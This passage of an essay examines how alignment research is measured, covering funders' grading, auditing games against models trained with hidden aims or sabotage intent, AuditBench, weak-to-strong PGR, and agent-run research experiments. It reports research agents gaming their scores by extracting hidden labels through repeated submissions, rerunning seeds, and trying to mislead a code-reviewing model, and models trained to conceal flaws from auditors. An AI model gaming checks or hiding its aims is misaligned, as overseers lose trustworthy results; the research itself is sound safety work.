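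An overall grade is therefore a poor measure of what most alignment researchers care about, because a company can make up for a D there with better marks elsewhere. Much of the evidence consists of documents, such as published policies and answers to the institute's questionnaire. These are useful for showing whether a company has made commitments that outsiders can hold it to, but they are at best indirect evidence of how its models behave. A company can raise its grade by publishing what it already does, and a funder or investor would be wrong to read that gain in openness as a gain in alignment.

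### Ways to fund research with unreliable measures

A funder that can't tell which project will succeed can spread its money across many. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this approach to venture capital, where a few successes make up for many failures. (The ARM Fund supports work on AI risk and shares a team with the Long-Term Future Fund.) The team also values grants for what it can learn from them. When other funders were sceptical of public videos about AI safety, it funded some partly to find out whether they were worth making.

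Like a venture capital investor, a safety funder can protect itself with a varied portfolio, but it learns much less from the results. An investor eventually learns which companies succeeded, because someone buys them or they go bankrupt, while a safety funder may never find out which grants mattered. The portfolio also protects the funder only if the projects are really different. Twenty interpretability projects that all rely on the same doubtful metric offer little protection, because they could all fail together if the metric is wrong.

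Funders who offer prizes don't have to predict who will succeed, as long as the organisers can define success. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger language models did worse. Entries were easy to check, and the organisers chose 11 winning tasks. When Google researchers then tried a larger model, performance still fell with size on only four of them, though all 11 had met the organisers' criterion. The choice of target matters more than the size of the prize. In the Center for AI Safety's models, a contest on detecting hidden triggers in models scored 390 QARYs per million dollars, while a slightly cheaper one on making models averse to power scored 9,900, almost entirely because the Center considered the second topic ten times as relevant.

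Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful. The funder has more evidence by then, and researchers don't have to describe their discoveries before making them. But researchers without savings need someone to support them in the meantime, perhaps an investor who will share the reward. A larger problem is that retroactive payments can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 30 units of harm. On average it does 10 units of harm, so nobody should start it. But if a funder pays 10 for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the project earns an average of 5. Such payments would encourage research that might speed up capabilities, unless the funder refuses to reward lucky results from reckless projects.

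The easiest improvement would be for funders to publish what they already know. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS but has not published them. Other donors could learn from even rough numbers, and critics could find the errors, as they did with the Center's model. Thomas-Walters quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that applicants to one of its career programmes monitored their results in very different ways, and that common standards might help.

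The UK AI Security Institute is well placed to test whether its selection picked out the better research. It has scores for 101 full proposals, of which it funded 60 and turned down 41, and it will have a final report from each funded project. Reviewers who didn't know the original scores could judge what both groups went on to produce. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so there is time to do this before another round.

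## Could the field have a score worth raising?

Funders could judge alignment research more easily if the researchers themselves could tell which of it was working. Marks, who compared alignment with fields that have trusted metrics, thinks the lack of a progress measure also slows the field's growth and keeps researchers from comparing approaches. Some researchers favor debate, where AI systems argue in front of a judge, and others favor interpretability. No measurement can settle which is more promising, so most defer to the field's few senior leaders, who have limited time to advise projects, disagree with each other and may be wrong.

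To score auditing, he proposes letting an AI agent investigate a standard set of models with known flaws and counting how often it finds the flaws. Researchers would then give the agent a new tool and count again. An auditing researcher's job would be to build tools that raise the agent's success rate.

This would change how researchers test their ideas. Model diffing, for instance, compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Researchers usually check a new diffing technique by asking whether its output seems to track real differences. Marks would give the technique to an agent and see whether the agent became better at discovering, for example, that a model trained on insecure code had become misaligned more broadly. Other researchers disturb a model's activations to elicit information it would normally suppress. Each of their methods has its own test, so nobody can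 say which works best. Testing them all on a shared set of flawed models would allow a direct comparison.

When Marks wrote this in August 2025, he knew of only one good test model for open-ended audits, so he claimed only that his score had "the right shape to be a progress metric".

### The auditing game

That one test model came from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an earlier paper by Marks and colleagues. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. The model in this paper, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had a hidden aim. It did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and concealed that it was doing so.

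*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training. The model first read documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. Marks adds that some of its bad behaviour arose purely by generalisation, so the model had learned more than a set of separate habits.

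Four teams of people played the game, and three found the hidden aim. This showed that an audit could uncover an aim that a model was trying to hide, but not which tools had helped the teams succeed, because people differ in skill, few are expert enough to play, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. The game also took a long time to set up. Marks estimates that the test model took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, although he thought he could make another like it in 1.5 to 3 months.

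### Replacing human auditors with agents

Researchers can have an AI agent start the same game afresh as many times as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that could chat with the test model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent held hundreds of short conversations and found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models, but a person still had to read the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the first agent's success rates may be too high, because it developed that agent on the same game it used as the test.

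The researchers varied the tools and found that interpretability and a search of the training data were key to winning. The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Agents succeeded with an SAE whose own training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the SAE had mostly served as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a tool would be much less useful on a model whose training data never described its flaw.

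They ran the game again with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. It pairs the activation verbaliser that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview with a second model, which tries to rebuild an activation $h$ from the verbaliser's description alone. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average error

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version. The training text did not include the Oxford documents. Agents with this tool could still find the cause of the model's behaviour, even when they had no access to its training data, which earlier winners had needed. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text did not help.

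This is better evidence than the original result for SAEs, though it has weaknesses. The researchers changed the grading rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, and they checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but it favoured the kind of tool they were testing. The tool also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. It mainly helped them connect a bias they had already noticed with its cause.

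Oddly, agents in the experiment that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents expected misalignment to come from later training, so they searched the later data when they had it. The extra data lowered the score because of this habit, which is unrelated to the quality of the search tool.

A copy of the test model shows how much audit results depend on details of training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same aim, using the same documents but simpler methods afterwards. On the original model, auditors had learned something about the biases by making the model write the user's next message (1.2% of attempts) or continue a passage about a misbehaving assistant (11.4%). Both methods almost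 never worked on the copy. The copy had an SAE latent that became active when the model exploited a bias, although the SAE was not trained on the Oxford documents. Nobody tested whether this latent would have helped an auditor.

### AuditBench

If tools perform so differently on two models with the same flaw, a useful score has to cover many models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from 14 behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

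They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The models often confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the team trained them not to. Half were trained only on examples of replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. The rest were also shown confessions as examples of what not to do, which made those models more secretive. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training, there were $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

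The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) while questioning a model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, or 896 per tool.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
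|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A way to make the model complete raw text, write the user's next message or continue a reply the agent has begun | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| A reply the agent has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the public audit tool | 30.9% |
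| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked by prompting the model rather than looking inside it. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. Five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on those models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They did slightly worse than chat on the more secretive models.

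A single average hides how much a tool's score can depend on how the models were trained. Text completion with a helper scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have scored only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Its average could therefore have been about 85% or about 31%, depending on which kind of model the benchmark used. This gap is not surprising, because the tool asks a model to continue a text, and models trained on documents about their own flaw may simply continue those documents. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

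Researchers would not know in advance which of these groups a real misaligned model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on many kinds of model and remain uncertain about which kind matters. A researcher who only wanted to raise the average could ignore the hardest group and keep improving on the documents.

### Tools that agents can't use

AuditBench's results also depend on how well the agent uses each tool. The agent never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. About half of the agents with transcripts then followed up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted flaw. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, which the agents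 then investigated.

The agents sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An SAE revealed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They struggled to think of the right hypothesis, though it is fairly easy to test once somebody suggests it.

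A researcher can therefore raise the score without learning anything new about a model, by packaging an existing tool so that a weak agent uses it properly, as happened with the helper model. Better packaging is useful to a company that audits models with agents. But if the aim is to compare interpretability with other approaches, the score mixes the value of a technique with the skill of the auditor, and a better agent could change the ranking. Ryan Greenblatt supported Marks's proposal overall but objected that a tool might help current agents a great deal by sparing them effort, yet hardly help people, who could just try harder.

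A later set of test models suggests that the score may also reflect how readily a model states its flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit of models with planted biases about race, gender or age in a clinical setting. Without interpretability tools, an agent's success correlated at 0.79 with how readily a model stated its bias. All three interpretability methods helped with the models biased about race, but steering lowered the recovery rate by 0.21 for those biased about age. If an auditor mostly finds the flaws that a model states, a high score may not mean much for a model that doesn't state them.

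### Counting the flaws an audit missed

Planted flaws still have one great advantage. When researchers audit an ordinary model, they can check whether each flaw they find is real, but they can't know how many they missed. With a planted flaw they know the answer, so they can measure

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted flaws the audit found}}{\text{all planted flaws}}.$$

Anthropic has used this to test its own audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They ran a light version of the company's usual audit on these and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor, who knew neither how many saboteurs there were nor which models they were, used the agent's transcripts to sort all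 five correctly within the two hours allowed. Tossing a coin for each model would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, and those transcripts had high scores. But the evidence was lost in the averages and the summary report. Anyone who compared only the average scores, as readers usually do for released models, would have passed both. The harmless models in this test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the averages harder to tell apart. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test shows little about models that do hide.

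Anthropic needed planted flaws to discover that its summary was leaving out this evidence. Treutlein and colleagues found a specific fault in an audit and a practical remedy, which is to have a person read the worst transcripts. That seems to me the best use of the method so far, and it didn't require anyone to maximise a score.

### How planted flaws may mislead

Greenblatt's main worry is that the test models will differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often expose them by talking to them cleverly. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. Some very powerful systems might be equally careless, but they would be easier to audit, so he thinks there is less to gain by preparing for them. AuditBench partly addresses his main worry by training its models to keep secrets. Its results support his concern, because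 most of the tools stopped helping as the models became harder to question.

Planted flaws may also be too easy to find because of how they are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways that researchers can read. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a clear trace.

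Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher who commented on Marks's post, doubts that small improvements in the score matter. He expects most methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so he thinks researchers should look for models that defeat every existing method, and for methods that obviously work on them. That seems much more important to him than whether a tool takes an agent from 50% to 60%. He thinks building good test models is the hard part and most of the value. Marks agrees that it is the hard part, but he thinks the continuous score is more informative than Roger believes, and that only agents make the game repeatable enough to guide a project while it is under way.

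AuditBench partly supports Roger's predictions. In the easiest version of a model that expressed scepticism about any law to regulate AI, agents with chat alone identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, agents with an SAE in 8, and agents with the best prompting tools in 15. That version was one of twelve models the team had used to develop its tools, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Other results were less extreme. For a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, Petri's transcripts raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64. Roger's prediction that each method's performance would vary enormously between models has held up better than his prediction that success rates would be 0% or 100%. A table showing which models each tool can solve is more informative than an average over all of them.

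Marks himself wrote that it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence for auditing methods came from planted flaws. He wanted tests on flaws that arose naturally, and suggested models already in public use with well-known faults, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on code or the flattery of the withdrawn GPT-4o. But recall then becomes uncertain again. Suppose users have discovered eight flaws in a model and an audit finds six of them, so its recall appears to be 75%. If the model has four more flaws that neither the users nor the audit noticed, the true figure is 50%. The missed flaws are also likely to be the best hidden ones.

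A year later, Marks and others tried a different way to test tools on natural behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), one model searched transcripts for surprising behaviour by another, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because two parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers ran each edited prompt many times, so they knew the true effect of every edit.

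They then showed a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The team chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions, across two tested models, three families of predictor and many attempts to get more out of the tools. A tool sometimes helped and sometimes misled the predictor. Its output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt without showing that one caused the other.

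The tools may still be useful for audits. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden aim, and most of the behaviours were simple. Anyone who can run the model can also try the edit, while auditors tend to use interpretability where no such check exists. Still, Karvonen and colleagues chose the test as the closest one they could check, and gains on planted flaws did not carry over to it. They conclude that when these tools seem to explain why a model did something, auditors should treat the explanation as suggestive until an experiment confirms it.

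### The argument between Marks and Ngo

Richard Ngo's objection would still apply even if the test models were much better. In the comments on Marks's post, he calls numbers-go-up science an oxymoron. He thinks great science replaces the concepts people used to frame their questions, which leaves no common scale for comparing the old theory with the new one. The bigger the advance, as with Newton's and Darwin's, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. If physicists had chosen a number to raise after Galileo, he argues, they would have missed most of what came later, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. He thinks machine learning already works this way, improving scores without explaining how its systems think, and he considers this an important part of why alignment is a problem.

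Ngo also thinks much of what Marks wants to fix should be left as it is. In his view, newcomers are unsure what to work on because the subject is confusing, and making them more confident would make them worse at finding the truth. He thinks researchers disagree about which approaches are working because nobody knows yet, and that good scientists can judge a project by checking their predictions against reality, without needing their peers' approval. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimising somebody else's proxy. He says a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads them. The years that interpretability researchers spent reducing reconstruction error are a fair example of what he fears.

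Marks replied that understanding and measurement are compatible, because a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed with Ngo's criticism of bad metrics and said it also applied to badly chosen problems. But he was proposing one particular problem, rather than inviting people to invent metrics for everything. Every auditing researcher could work on it, and it would reveal gradual progress over several years. If Ngo thought it was a bad problem, Marks wanted to hear why.

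Both therefore reject the more common view, found in *Making progress bars for Alignment*, that flawed targets are better than none because they give people something to aim at. That post announced a hackathon for new alignment tests. As a sensible precaution, some teams would deliberately build models that scored very well on a safety benchmark without having the values it was meant to measure.

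People still disagree about whether anyone understands alignment well enough to choose a good target. Ngo doesn't criticise auditing games in detail, because he thinks any target chosen in advance at this stage will probably be wrong. Marks thinks his own work on audits gives him enough understanding to choose auditing games. Another commenter sided with Marks, arguing that Ngo's advice suits people who can already recognise good research, but that if alignment results are hard to check, everyone else has to trust the experts, and a shared test would let them rely less on that trust.

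Experiments since then have supported auditing games more than the score. Using the games, researchers found that Anthropic's audit summaries had a fault, that agents often ignore useful tools, and that a promising use of SAEs had depended on access to the right documents. They learned this by varying one condition at a time, which fits Ngo's idea of science quite well. But anyone who had only maximised the average on AuditBench would have concentrated on making models recite documents about themselves. For now, the evidence supports using the games to compare methods under known conditions, but not yet treating a higher success rate as the field's goal.

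### A target with an exact answer

Theoretical work has a different kind of target, in which mathematics determines the right answer and no one has to plant a flaw. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center aims to estimate how a neural network behaves from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with less computation than running it on many inputs would take.

Suppose a network computes $f(x)$ from an input $x$, and researchers want its average output over a specified distribution of inputs, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$. They can always run it on $n$ random inputs and take the average. If the outputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical error is

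$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so an estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs. A method that reads the weights succeeds if it gets equally close with less computation.

For a network with a single neuron, this is easy. Let the neuron multiply its inputs by weights $w$, add them up and replace a negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly

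$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, w \cdot x)\big] = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\lVert w \rVert.$$

Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to bring the typical error down to 1%, while the formula needs only the length of the weight vector, $\lVert w \rVert$. Networks with many layers generally have no such formula. The inputs to later neurons depend on one another in complicated ways, and the method has to determine which dependencies matter.

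This target avoids several of the problems with auditing games. Researchers can check an estimate by running the network long enough, and they can state exactly how much computation the method saved. The target is also closer to what Ngo wants than most metrics, because a method can do well across many networks only by exploiting something true about how they work. Such a method might help with safety by estimating the chance of a disastrous output too rare to appear in any test, since the causes of that output are already in the weights.

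The method gives an exact answer, but to a narrower question than whether a model is aligned, and turning it into a safety measure would take several more steps. Someone has to specify the distribution of inputs, so the method would not by itself cover situations that a test left out. Someone also has to define a disastrous output precisely enough to compute it, which is much harder for "deceives its developers" than for a number above some threshold. And a method that works on small networks might take more compute than sampling when applied to a large language model.

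## Can AI agents do alignment research whose results are hard to check?

Laboratories hope AI agents will speed up alignment research, because human researchers are scarce. Once a research problem has a score, agents can make far more attempts to raise it than people can. But after thousands of attempts, they are likely to find ways to raise the score that have nothing to do with what it is supposed to measure.

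### Performance gap recovered

Agents have already optimised one score from research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Nobody can yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so researchers have a small, weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and gets many of them wrong. Researchers then train the strong model on these labels and check whether it becomes more accurate than the weak model.

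Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Weak-to-strong generalization*. They scored it by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weakly supervised baseline and a fully supervised ceiling that a training method closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}.$$

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is $(75-60)/(80-60) = 0.75$. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

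Researchers can calculate PGR only because they have the correct labels and hide them during training. People supervising a superhuman system would not have these labels. A small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's, so a method that corrects for the model's mistakes may not correct for the person's. Finally, measurement errors change PGR more when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. In the example, a one-point error in measuring the result changes PGR by 0.05. If the teacher and the ceiling were only 5 points apart, the same error would change it by 0.2.

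### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents tried to raise PGR. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best one. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a vaguely worded direction to start from. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code on a forum. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Within five days, their best method reached 0.97. The work took 800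 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

This result is striking, but the two sides had different resources. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have had 112 hours. The researchers also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. One of the simple methods the agents invented trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a slower rate. It scored 0.68, three times the human result, although one of the four methods the researchers had tuned also relied on confident labels. Either the human baseline was easy to beat, or part of the agents' score came from trying many variants against the same test.

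The agents also raised their scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In a second task, checking answers to mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In a third, judging whether programs were correct, agents simply wrote tests and ran the programs on them. Some agents retrained a model with many random seeds, kept the version that happened to score highest, and built on it.

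One trick was to extract the hidden labels from the score. An agent changed its prediction on a single example and resubmitted the rest unchanged. With 1,000 test examples and a gap of 20 points, one more correct answer would raise the PGR by 0.005, so the agent could tell which label was right. Agents used this on the examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

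*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to measure the final result. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably too high. Testing on harder examples of the same kind did not solve the problem, because in mathematics and code the shortcuts worked on those too.

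A better check was to apply the agents' methods to tasks they had not been developed for. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the best human result for code. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on code it made the student worse than its teacher. This method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

Finally, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its shorter account, but the method named in the full report had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. So far, a large gain in PGR on small models has not led to a measurable gain on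 a production model.

Anthropic says the result does not show that AI models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment on problems closer to everyday alignment work. The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and the invention of unsupported claims. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the failure out of a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

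The score resembles PGR, with a perfect benchmark result as the ceiling. If training raises a model's benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages. An agent can't score well on this measure while neglecting a benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero.

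The team also made the score harder to game than PGR had been. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in writing before they knew its result, and another model read the code to check that it used no benchmark data and no stronger model as a teacher. The team also used a separate benchmark that the agents never learned about to test whether the improvement extended beyond the scored benchmarks.

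The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept that gain on models up to 4.7 times larger, and most did better in conversations run by Petri, the automated auditor. The result did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to raise, so the score was a better guide when it combined several different tests of the same failure.

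Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written about at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and the team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

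Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison, because the agents revised their ideas many times after seeing results, while the researchers could not revise theirs. This mattered a lot because a method scored zero if it reduced a model's general abilities too far. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen the problem might have fixed it in an afternoon.

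The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so regressional Goodhart inflates it. Comparing the agents' results with the average human idea further exaggerates their advantage. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

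In a separate comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that one more idea adds little when researchers have already written a lot about a failure. It does not show that agents can do without human ideas, because both groups had read the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

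### What the agents' scores left out

The check on general abilities shows how much interpretation even a numerical experiment needs. Anthropic reports that the agents improved benchmark scores "without degrading capabilities". But in the full report, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check because it used only 200 prompts, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

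No single drop was statistically significant, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. A fair coin lands tails ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests, because some of the runs shared a starting model and all used the same prompts. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing changed, a caveat the shorter account omits.

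They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their code. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts for its failure. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but the number of missed cases is unknown.

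In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 selected training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This suggests that a weaker model could help align a stronger one. But the audit was the target in this trial, so it could not serve as an independent test, which it had done for the small models. The team also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reward training on other tasks, which developers use to turn models into capable agents.

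### Research questions without a score

Most research has no numerical score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. The papers' authors then graded the results.

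They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents then tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too easily. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started over, even though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

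The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. When one outside AI reviewer was more generous than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

If AI reviewers can recognise good research, their verdicts could serve as a score for training agents to do open-ended research. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out, researchers would have to give the reviewers good papers too.

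Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the agents' logs. The agents began with attractive claims and abandoned them when the evidence was poor. This contrasts with the PGR experiment, perhaps because these agents had no precise score to exploit. The agents' failure was easier to recognise than a false success would have been, at least for people who had spent months on the same question.

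Two papers are a small sample, only one of them was close to alignment, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. The study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, but newer models may do better. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar trouble with a different system. Three of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper failed, and the fourth was accepted at an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

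Acceptance at an ordinary conference would not prove that agents can do alignment research whose results are hard to check, either. NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also have agents write many papers cheaply, submit them all and report only the ones that were accepted.

### Three ways to judge research

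The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to understand these mixed results in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people judge it. They judge "number go up" work by a quantitative metric, such as PGR or a sycophancy benchmark. In ordinary empirical science, they also consider whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. These judgements are less exact, but scientists have a good record of making them because they can test their theories' predictions.

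Conceptual research has no such check when people need to judge it, so they can only think about it and argue. Carlsmith's examples in alignment include identifying new threats, developing strategies that nobody can test yet, and making an overall case that a system is safe. Philosophers and futurists work the same way, and their disagreements can last for centuries.

In the two Anthropic experiments, agents worked to improve a measurable score, while Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary empirical science. None of these experiments tested conceptual research, which is the hardest kind to check, so the agents' successes are weakest as evidence about that kind of work.

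Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He wants to automate empirical research first, then use it to test ways of judging the rest of alignment research, such as having AI systems debate each other or studying how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. His immediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he doubts that building one will take major conceptual advances. But he thinks deciding whether to trust such a system would be partly a conceptual problem.

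### Can people check human-level research?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that much of the field is already measurable. Researchers can use PGR for work on supervising stronger models, automated audits for released models, and automated attacks for work on control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from doing harm. For other topics, he would write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and revise it whenever they found a way to cheat.

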